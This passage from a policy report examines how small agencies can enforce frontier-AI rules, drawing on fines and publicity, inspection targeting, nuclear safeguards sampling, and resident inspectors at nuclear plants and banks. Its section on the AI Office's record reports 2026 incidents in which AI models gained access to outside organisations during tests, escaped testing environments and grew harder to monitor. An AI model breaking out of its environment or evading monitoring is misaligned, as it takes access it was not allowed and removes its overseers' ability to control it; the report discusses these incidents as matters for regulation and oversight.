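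Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first fine. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at nearby workplaces in the same industry, depending on whether the fine was just above or just below the threshold. Both groups had a neighbour with a similar fine, so any difference between them came from the publicity.

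After a press release, violations at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres fell by 73 percent, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. Smaller improvements occurred up to 50 kilometres away, and fewer workers suffered injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. That estimate depends on the method, and Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put it at "at least 40".

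Employers seem to have feared what other people would do with the news. The draft found improvements where labour unions were strong and none where they were weak, which suggests that publicity worked when employees could demand changes. In later slides, Johnson (2022) also reported larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers. Customers can also react. Starbucks stopped doing business with a flavourings maker a week after OSHA publicised violations there. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about a press release than about the fine.

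### How one penalty changes what other firms expect

A firm does not know p. It has to guess, and the best evidence it has is what the agency has done to others.

Suppose a developer thinks its agency is either tough or timid. A tough agency would punish half of all serious breaches, and a timid one only 2 percent. The developer thinks there is one chance in six that the agency is tough, so it puts its own chance of punishment at

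(1/6 × 50%) + (5/6 × 2%) = 10%

In the example above, the developer's estimate of p is 10 percent and the expected fine is $204 million. If the agency then fines a rival, the developer should now think there are five chances in six that the agency is tough, because a tough agency was 25 times as likely as a timid one to impose that fine. The developer's estimate of p rises to 42 percent, and the expected fine rises to about $860 million. The early release is no longer profitable, since it would bring in only $570 million.

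By bringing one case, the agency has changed the calculation for every developer that heard about it. If the agency had instead let the rival's breach pass, the developer's estimate would have fallen to about 6 percent, and each further unpunished breach would lower it more.

This also helps explain why the effect at the paper mills faded. An agency's staff and political priorities change, so firms give more weight to recent penalties than to old ones. An agency that relies on occasional penalties to deter other firms has to keep imposing them.

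Publicity may also show managers which rules the agency cares about, or remind them that the rules exist. Frontier developers don't need the reminder, because they employ lawyers to follow the AI Office. The summer's incidents were in the news around the world before any regulator had acted, so an official announcement would mainly add the finding that a company had broken the law. That finding might matter to corporate customers, insurers and employees. AI researchers have few unions, but they have a great deal of bargaining power because rivals are eager to hire them.

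### Why AI developers may be harder to deter

The small number of frontier developers need not prevent a fine against one from deterring the others. The 23 authorities in Shimshack and Ward's study oversaw an average of about nine mills each, which is close to the number of companies at or near the AI frontier. The mills' response therefore came from groups small enough for every firm to know about every fine. Johnson's estimate that a press release can replace 210 inspections should not be applied to frontier AI, because it depends on there being hundreds of workplaces to influence.

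A more serious difference is that the mills' violations were visible. They appeared in the monthly reports, which Shimshack and Ward tested and found no sign that mills had falsified. The mills were uncertain about whether anyone would punish them. AI developers can also hope that nobody finds out. It helps to split p into three parts:

p = chance of discovery × chance that the agency acts × chance that the penalty survives in court

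If the three chances are 50, 50 and 40 percent, their product, p, is 10 percent. A successful case raises developers' estimates of the second and third chances but has little effect on the first. If a company believes outsiders have a 5 percent chance of discovering that it skipped an internal test, p cannot exceed 5 percent, however aggressively the agency enforces the rules. Exemplary fines should therefore work best against breaches that become known without an inspection, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, and worst against those that leave traces only in a developer's own records.

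A rich company can pay fines more easily, and it can also fight them in the EU courts for years. At the paper mills, by comparison, fines came an average of a little over five months after the violation. If a developer expects to pay in five years, and could earn 10 percent a year by investing the money elsewhere, a $2 billion fine is equivalent to paying about $1.2 billion today. By the time it pays, the model will be obsolete, and the executives who approved it may have left.

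The agency also has more to lose in a long case. A team of 35 or 40 that assigns ten people to one lawsuit gives up at least a quarter of its capacity. Losing because the court reads the law narrowly would do more damage than losing because the company's conduct was not as bad as it seemed, since every developer would learn that a whole class of conduct is safe, rather than just that the agency misjudged one case. Officials may therefore prefer cases they are sure to win, which are often against smaller firms with fewer lawyers. The largest developers would then see a series of successful penalties and correctly conclude that the agency does not take on companies like them.

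Some harms are also too large for any penalty to match. Suppose a breach has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. The EU can fine the company no more than 3 percent of its turnover, and a court awarding damages could not take more than the company owns. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore give too little weight to a catastrophe, even if punishment is certain to follow. Penalties can still help if they apply to risky conduct before anything has gone wrong, such as a missing evaluation or a false statement to the regulator, but those breaches are among the hardest to discover.

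### The AI Office's record since August 2026

The AI Office has not yet fined a developer under its new powers. It began by sending out information requests on 24 August, with questions that varied by company. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

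The safety questions went to a smaller group. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but others had not because the Commission had already been in close contact with those companies. The Office wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

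The AI Office sent the requests a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor the newest models.

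According to Uuk's summary of a spokesperson's account, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Any penalty for this would depend on how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. A few days earlier, Virkkunen had said that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

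The Commission may have a way around the exemption. In early December Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to people familiar with the matter, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The case would then be about the developer's duty to manage risk, and the escape would be evidence that the developer had not done so. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

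This would be a risky first case. Developers would learn from the outcome whether the Act applies to their models in the laboratory, where some of the most dangerous work takes place. If the Commission lost, only a change in the law could extend the Act to that work. The two companies also disclosed the incidents themselves, so a heavy fine might discourage others from disclosing theirs.

The AI Office could start with easier cases. If a company was already required to publish a training-data summary and did not, the Office could prove the breach without a technical evaluation. Fining a company for ignoring an information request would be simpler still. Neither case would reveal much about safety, but either would show that the Office is willing to fine someone. At the paper mills, that willingness seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine.

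Warnings without fines had no measurable effect on the mills, which is also a reason for the AI Office not to stop at requests. Its requests are more useful than warnings because they produce information the Office can use later, but developers will probably take them less seriously if nothing follows. The civil society groups behind November's open letter also urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the Act's full range of powers.

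### Europe's platform law and the American states

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for how quickly the Commission opens cases. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, and later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. If the AI Office begins proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have acted about as quickly after gaining its powers as the Commission did against X.

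Regulators can open a case much faster than they can finish one. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening proceedings. At the same pace, a fine for the AI incidents of summer 2026 would come around the end of 2028. The platform law used against X also has a higher maximum fine, 6 percent of turnover.

In the meantime, an open case can itself have some effect, as Christoph believes the early platform cases did. The lawyers and safety staff of a developer under investigation have to spend time responding, and the developer may settle by offering binding commitments. A settlement avoids years in court and the risk of losing. Whether it deters other developers depends on what the company has to give up. If they see a rival settle by promising to do what it was already doing, they have little reason to raise their estimate of p.

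It is unclear whether any US state has yet brought a case under its frontier AI law. A suit in California would have to deter firms almost entirely through publicity, since the largest fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Johnson's results are somewhat encouraging, because OSHA's fines were small too. However, the American Economic Association suggests in its summary of Johnson's work that the decline of unions and local newspapers may have weakened the effect of such publicity. Frontier developers get plenty of press coverage, but they have kept growing even though much of it is critical. A court's finding that a company broke its own published safety promises would matter more than another critical article, particularly to customers who had relied on those promises.

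## How should a small agency choose what to inspect?

Penalties and publicity can deter only breaches that somebody might discover, and a small agency can look at only a fraction of what firms do. It can select inspection targets at random, by assessed risk, or by past conduct.

If the agency chooses sites at random, every firm has some chance of a visit and cannot reduce it by looking respectable. Random visits also show how common breaches are: if inspectors find problems at 5 of 50 sites, roughly a tenth of all sites probably have them. But most random visits go to firms that have done nothing wrong. Choosing by risk wastes fewer visits, as long as officials can tell which firms are risky. Choosing by past conduct takes less insight, because officials need only the results of the last inspection, and it gives firms a reason to keep a clean record.

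### Experiments with random inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that had a random inspection with 409 similar firms that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections cut jobs, reduced sales or drove firms out of business.

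One study of workplace inspections counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so a workplace can become safer while its recorded injuries rise. An AI agency would have the same problem if it judged its inspections by the number of incidents developers report.

A larger, federal lottery covered 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces between 2001 and 2010 and gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4 percent at the workplaces inspectors visited. That reduction fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine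 and Toffel, 2023) later put the reduction at 9 percent over five years. The earlier estimate may be lower partly because it does not account for OSHA's visits to about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years.

Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to predict where a visit would prevent the most. Going where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

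Random inspections can also show whether firms' reports are true. The Bank of Italy inspects small mutual banks without warning. Each year it excludes the soundest ones, and a confidential algorithm ranks the remaining 143 or so. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, found that a bank's place in the ranking had little to do with its condition, so the choice of which ones to inspect was close to random. Teams of about five inspectors visited an average of 77 banks a year.

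In the quarter after a visit, the inspected banks increased the loans they classified as bad by about 3.6 percent, compared with eligible banks that were not visited. The banks reported to the supervisor every month but had apparently been hiding losses by continuing to lend to companies that could not repay. Inspectors could read credit files and emails that never appear in the monthly reports. The inspected banks then reduced their lending by about 2.3 percent for almost two years, but the reduction fell entirely on struggling companies.

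The Californian and Italian studies compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, so neither shows whether officials would have done better by choosing for themselves which firms to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, using 960 heavily polluting plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). A lottery assigned 481 of the plants to a programme that guaranteed one inspection early in the year and gave a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

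This more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants complied only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they went to half the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they thought dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the officials had poor information about the plants.

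Officials can still misjudge how to divide their time. Federal Reserve supervisors spend more than three times as many hours on the riskiest banks as on the safest, but Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the riskiest banks should get even more, given how much good those hours do. Giving safe banks too large a share of the hours weakens the supervisors' response to risk by about 30 percent.

Firms can also mislead an agency that relies on their own figures. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that targeting inspections by injury rate sends OSHA to many firms that follow the rules and misses dangerous ones that under-report. An AI agency that concentrated on the developers that disclosed the most incidents would similarly encourage them to disclose fewer.

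### Harrington's model: closer scrutiny after a breach

Firms in the United States complied with environmental rules much of the time, even though regulators rarely pursued the violations they found and the expected fine was small compared with the cost of complying. This long puzzled economists. In 1988 one of them, Winston Harrington, explained how it could happen if the agency treats firms according to their past conduct.

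In Harrington's model, the agency inspects one group of firms rarely and another often. When it finds a violation in the lightly watched group, it moves the firm to the closely watched one. The firm can return by passing an inspection.

Suppose an agency oversees 100 firms and can make 20 inspections a year. Compliance costs each firm $100,000 a year, and the law caps the fine at $80,000. If the agency spreads its inspections evenly, a violator expects to pay $16,000 a year, so nobody complies. Even if the agency could inspect every firm every year, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying.

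The agency now puts 80 firms in the lightly watched group and 20 in the closely watched one, and makes ten inspections in each. A firm in the first group has a one-in-eight chance of an inspection each year. If it fails the inspection, it pays nothing but moves to the second group, where it has a one-in-two chance of an inspection each year and pays $80,000 every time it fails.

If a closely watched firm keeps violating, it stays in that group and pays an average of $40,000 a year. If it complies, it waits an average of two years for the inspection that releases it, and then violates for an average of eight years before inspectors catch it again:

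average cost of violating = 50% × $80,000 = $40,000 a year

average cost of complying until release = (2 × $100,000) / (2 + 8) = $20,000 a year

The firm therefore complies while the agency is watching it closely, even if the firm discounts future costs by 10 percent a year. Ten firms move in each direction every year, so at any time 20 firms are complying where none did before. The agency has not added inspections or raised the fine, and it collects no fines because the firms it would fine are complying.

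Firms comply to escape close scrutiny, so the agency has to relax its scrutiny of those that do. If it watched every offender closely forever, offenders would gain nothing by complying and would go back to paying $40,000 a year. Requiring two clean inspections instead of one would make firms comply for longer but give them less reason to start.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that this result may not hold if firms differ and the agency doesn't know what compliance costs them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play the firms in a laboratory. The players' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, probably because people do not calculate so exactly. *Regulatory dealing* gives a rival explanation of the original puzzle, in which the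 agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

The EU's code of practice sorts developers into similar groups. The Commission promises signatories more trust and expects to question other developers more. But a company chooses its group by deciding whether to sign, whereas in Harrington's model inspectors assign companies to groups based on what they find. To get the same effect, the AI Office would have to watch a signatory more closely after finding a breach and ease off after clean checks. Close scrutiny takes up engineers' time and may delay a release, so it could worry even a company that can earn the expected fine in a day.

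### How nuclear inspectors cover 1,300 sites

An AI agency has so few developers to oversee that it can visit them all. Choosing what to check during a visit is harder, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with that problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors. It reported that they made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. They spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is enough for about 38 people on site worldwide on any given day, or about 11 days a year at each location.

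The agency is also short of money. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reported that the United States and China provide 45 percent of its budget, "roughly US$250 million", and have been paying late. If the $250 million is their combined share, the total budget is about $550 million, and only part of that funds safeguards. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon.

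Inspectors can cover so many sites because they don't need to watch the material all the time. Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock, and inspectors check whether they balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be zero, apart from measurement error. But in a plant that processes tonnes of material, that error can be large enough to hide a small theft.

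Seals and cameras extend inspectors' work between visits. An intact seal on a container gives inspectors good reason to think its contents have not changed since they last measured them. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In June 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the agency's head said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Reuters, 2026). Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived or where it was.

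At some plants, inspectors also arrive at random with only hours' notice. The operator has to file its records before learning whether anyone will come, so it cannot tidy up only the records inspectors are about to check. A few such visits can discourage cheating all year, because inspectors might compare any day's records with the plant.

### How many items to check

Inspectors who visit a store of sealed containers can measure only some of them. To decide how many, they use the formula

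n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number the operator has falsified, b is the highest chance of missing all the falsified items that the inspectors will accept, and n is the number to check. The chance that a given falsified item stays out of the sample is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

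| Items | Falsified items | Checks needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 21 |
| 100 | 5 | 37 |
| 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 900 |

If an operator has falsified a tenth of the items, inspectors need about the same number of checks for 1,000 items as for 100. A small team can therefore detect widespread cheating even at a very large site, but it has to check nearly everything to find a single false item.

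Nuclear inspectors can often check only a sample of items because a thief would need to steal from many of them. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If each of 100 containers holds 0.8 kilograms, a thief has to empty ten of them, and inspectors who check 21 will probably find at least one that is empty. The thief could instead take 80 grams from every container, so inspectors also have to weigh some containers precisely.

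The formula assumes that a check always reveals a falsified item. If inspectors recognised only half of the falsified items they checked, they would need about 41 checks to find at least one of ten falsified items. If only one item were falsified, they would have a 50 percent chance of finding it even if they checked all 100.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War that year, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not normally enter.

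Larger samples would not have helped. Inspectors drew their samples from Iraq's own list, and they could have checked every item on it without finding the secret programme.

The IAEA responded by looking for signs of undeclared activity. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states give more information and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors also collect dust that may contain traces of enriched uranium, and the agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025.

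These methods work better than checking declarations alone, but they can be slow. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of an organised nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up sites and refused some experienced inspectors, which made it harder to establish what had happened.

The IAEA also admits when it cannot judge. It no longer draws conclusions about states that still have an old form of agreement that limits inspections (IAEA, 2025). An AI agency could likewise publish a list of the claims it could not check, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval.

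### Sampling a developer's claims

A frontier developer makes many separate claims about its models, and a small team could check a sample of them, much as nuclear inspectors check a sample of containers. The developer would file a complete list of its claims, with a digital fingerprint of the records behind each one. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the records, so it would work somewhat like a seal. The agency would draw its sample only after receiving the list.

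| Claim | What the agency would sample | What officials would check |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Individual test runs | Whether the full logs support the reported result and a rerun gives a similar one |
| Use of computing power | Days of data-centre records | Whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running |
| Security controls | Accounts that can reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Whether each account holder has permission and still needs it |
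| Models in internal use | Entries in the developer's register of models | Whether the developer tested each model as it promised |

Checks like these would be cheaper if developers planned for them. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, writes that the IAEA encourages designers to consider safeguards before they build a nuclear plant, because adding equipment later is costly. The equivalent in AI would be software that records each training and test run in a standard form.

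The AI Office could demand much of this material under its existing powers. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing such a demand as for other breaches of the model rules, so a developer could not lower its maximum fine by withholding records that show a breach.

Suppose a developer reports on ten models a year and makes 100 claims about each, and one official needs two working days to check a claim. Checking a sample of 21 claims per model would take 420 days, or about two officials working for a year. Checking 90 claims per model would take 1,800 days, or about eight officials. CAISI has about six people for each developer it has an agreement with, and they have other work.

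A small team could check enough claims to find widespread falsification, but not enough to reliably find a single false claim. If one of 100 claims is false, a sample of 21 misses it 79 percent of the time. The agency's odds improve if the developer does this repeatedly. If the developer makes one false claim among 100 for each of its ten models, and the agency samples 21 claims per model, the chance that it misses all ten false claims is only about 9 percent.

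Claims also differ in importance. A false result from a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon matters far more than an out-of-date security permission. The agency could always check the five most important claims and spend the other 16 checks on a random sample of the remaining 95. If ten of those 95 were false, it would still have about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one. This approach depends on officials knowing in advance which five claims matter most. In Gujarat, officials with poor information still chose which plants to inspect much better than a lottery would have, but they had years of experience with polluting plants.

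Harrington's idea would also help. The agency could normally check 21 claims per model, but check 90 for any developer it had caught making a false one. With five developers, a staff of 30 could check at most three that closely at once, even if it did nothing else. If most developers cheated at the same time, they could overwhelm the agency, and the threat of closer scrutiny would lose its force.

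An agency that samples models from the developer's register will miss a dangerous model that the developer left off it. Records of computing power might show a gap if training the model took a large share of the company's chips. But a developer can make an existing model more dangerous with a little extra training, which might use too little computing power to stand out. In that case the agency would probably learn of the model only if an employee reported it or outsiders noticed something it did.

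## Should inspectors be assigned permanently to each developer?

An official who dealt with one developer every week might hear about a model the company had left off its register. American regulators already assign officials to a single nuclear plant or one of the biggest banks for years at a time. Those officials can read almost any document, sit in on meetings and question staff.

The officials can work outside the firm's building. The OCC stations examiners inside large American banks, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Federal Reserve supervisors spend most of their time reading a bank's regular reports and asking about anything odd. Occasionally they pick one subject and go through the underlying data.

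Bank supervisors mainly ask whether a bank manages its risks well, and leave individual decisions to the bank. A team inspecting an AI developer in the same way would study how the developer decides that a model is safe to use. The team would repeat a test itself only if the result was surprising or the documentation seemed inadequate.

### Why frontier AI might suit permanent teams

Peter Wills argued in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that AI developers need supervision by officials who can demand information, use their own judgement, and delay, change or reverse the release of a model. Later writers went further and proposed a permanent team for each company.

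Permanently assigned inspection teams are expensive, so governments use them only where an accident could do great harm and there are few firms to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve reserved its closest supervision for eight banking groups. Frontier AI also has few firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten.

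AI developers also change quickly. An annual inspection works for a factory that makes the same product in the same way all year, but a developer may train several models between visits. Companies also learn what standard reports must cover and adjust their practices to fit, but they find it harder to prepare for an official who can ask about anything.

Much of the danger may also arise before a model reaches customers. A company might use a new model to write code for the next one, or thieves might copy it from the company's servers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any dangerous properties will probably emerge during training. They also point to risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

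Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that laws should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, because laws that apply to models above a certain size go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many larger ones. It would almost certainly have fallen below the size threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed that month. A team that follows the company would not need to wait for lawmakers to redefine which models are dangerous. But Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law should require of these companies, so their argument supports watching the whole company but doesn't settle how closely.

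Because there is no agreed measure of AI risk, officials have to rely more on judgement, which favours people who know the company well. The lack of a measure also makes it harder for anyone else to tell when the officials' judgement has become too lenient.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety agency, had no inspector stationed there. For hours its officials depended on incomplete and confusing information from the company. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had faced a similar stuck valve in 1977, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

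The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a resident inspector programme in 1977 and had begun sending inspectors to some plants before the accident. Afterwards, it expanded the programme so that at least two inspectors would live near each plant and work only there. Every operating plant still has two, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a March 2026 summary of changes to its inspections.

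Residents usually start the day by reading the control-room logs and the problems workers reported overnight, then go to the managers' morning meeting. During the week they walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and check that safety equipment is ready for use. They sometimes visit at night or on weekends. They can go almost anywhere in the plant, but they don't operate anything. They report their findings to a supervisor in an NRC regional office.

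Two generalists cannot judge everything in a nuclear plant, so specialists in engineering, radiation protection, security and emergency planning visit from the regional offices. Two residents at each of 54 plants come to 108 people, while the NRC expects to use the equivalent of about 2,280 full-time staff this year. That is about 20 other employees for every resident, though many of them license reactors or do research. An AI agency that copied the two residents but left out the specialists would be copying only a small part of the system.

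The specialist part is now shrinking. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a leaner programme that, together with earlier and proposed changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Regional teams will be smaller and visit less often. Inspectors will do some of the teams' work remotely, and the residents will take over part of it. The NRC says that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. That may be true, but an inspection may also find very little because it deters carelessness.

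The agency is also losing staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* records 17 hires and 289 departures between October 2025 and March 2026. The departures equal about an eighth of the staff the agency expects to use this year, but they include temporary employees and cover the whole agency, so there could be many more or far fewer vacancies among resident inspectors than this suggests. The NRC also did not finish some of its planned inspections in 2025, which it attributes to the government shutdown that began that October rather than to the loss of staff.

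A vacancy matters more in a team of two than in a large office. If one resident inspector leaves and the NRC takes six months to find a replacement, the plant has half its usual coverage during that time. The regional office can lend a substitute, but that person won't have the knowledge of the plant that residents are there to provide.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole in it about the size of a pineapple. Reactor water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

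Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout and had seen some of the signs, including boric acid deposits and air filters that kept clogging with rust. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion. Inspectors did not recognise what the signs meant, and the NRC had rated the plant's operator a good performer. The plant also had only one resident inspector for about a year in the late 1990s.

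The company made things worse by giving the NRC false information about the state of the lid. Its owner, FirstEnergy, later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The resident inspectors could have asked to see the lid during a shutdown, when people can get near it, but they had little reason to doubt a company that appeared to be doing well.

A second failure happened at headquarters. In autumn 2001 NRC staff suspected that nozzles at Davis-Besse were cracked, and they drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision, but the NRC's leaders disputed that finding. More resident inspectors would not have changed the decision, because officials at headquarters made it.

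The resident inspectors' mistake is the more instructive one for AI. They had access to the evidence but had not learned to connect rust in a filter with a hole in the reactor. An official stationed at an AI company could similarly read every incident report and miss the pattern, particularly if no such accident had happened before. The NRC could fix the problem fairly simply by training inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion once it knew about it, but officials overseeing AI don't yet have a list of signs to learn.

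### Teams at the largest banks

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest and most important American banking groups, 120 to 160 in total. Each team followed only its own bank. It received figures at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly, and it met people at every level from the board down to specialists in one line of business. In these meetings officials could ask how a manager had become comfortable with a risky decision, which no standard form would capture.

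The team and the bank expect to deal with each other for years, so both have reasons to cooperate. A bank that hides something invites a much more intrusive investigation, and officials who make pointless demands will get slower and less helpful answers. But the bank still decides how to organise most of the information, and 20 people cannot read everything that a company with 200,000 employees produces.

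Large teams can also watch the wrong part of a company. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost the bank about $6.2 billion. The New York Times reported that roughly 110 officials from the OCC and the New York Fed worked inside the bank, but none worked in the offices of the unit responsible. That unit was supposed to invest spare cash prudently, so it had seemed less risky than the trading desks.

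A dedicated team can also find problems without getting them fixed fast enough, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank was much smaller than the eight giants, but by then it also had its own Federal Reserve team, and officials had seen many of its problems. The Fed's review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Eisenbach and colleagues found that extra hours of supervision make banks safer on average, which doesn't rule out expensive failures like this one.

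After the 2008 crisis, the Fed also found that teams devoted to one bank could miss dangers that all the banks shared. It began to run more "horizontal" examinations, in which officials look at the same question at several banks. For AI, a horizontal examination might compare how each developer tests its models' ability to help make a biological weapon. Officials who had seen only one company's test might not notice that it was much easier than the others.

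### Two, ten or twenty officials per developer

Suppose an agency wants a permanent team at each of six frontier developers. The teams would need specialists to call on, as nuclear residents do. If the agency employs one specialist at headquarters for every two team members (an assumption, and a modest one by the NRC's standards), it needs these numbers:

| Officials per developer | Team members | With specialists | Comparison with today's agencies |
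|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 18 | More than half of CAISI's staff |
| 10 | 60 | 90 | The British institute's entire technical staff |
| 20 | 120 | 180 | One and a half times the technical staff of CAISI and the British institute combined |

CAISI therefore has enough staff for pairs today, but it would need the legal right to place them and would have only 12 people left for everything else. The sampling described earlier would also take up all of a pair's time, since checking 21 claims about each of ten models would occupy about two officials for a year. The pair couldn't do that properly while also attending meetings and getting to know the staff.

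Ten officials could do both and still cover for someone on leave. But the AI Office's safety unit, with just over 40 people, could supply only six or seven per developer, even if it stopped all its other work. Twenty per developer would match the Federal Reserve's teams in 2014, but a developer with 5,000 employees would still have 250 for every official.

Finding 180 people with the right skills would be harder than paying for them. CAISI spends about $500,000 a year for each member of staff, including computing and other costs. At that rate, 180 people would cost $90 million a year, or $15 million per developer. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about two hours. Developers could cover the cost through compulsory fees, as companies in other industries do. Fees cover about 93 percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, according to the agency.

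The number of developers may not stay at six. If it becomes cheap to build models with today's most dangerous capabilities, dozens of companies could do it. An agency would then have to keep permanent teams at only the largest or most advanced developers and check the rest less often.

### How supervisors come to side with the firm

Permanent assignment makes regulatory capture more likely, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. This is because inspectors spend years with one company and have wide freedom to decide what to pursue. Much of their work is also confidential, so outsiders cannot easily see when they have become too lenient.

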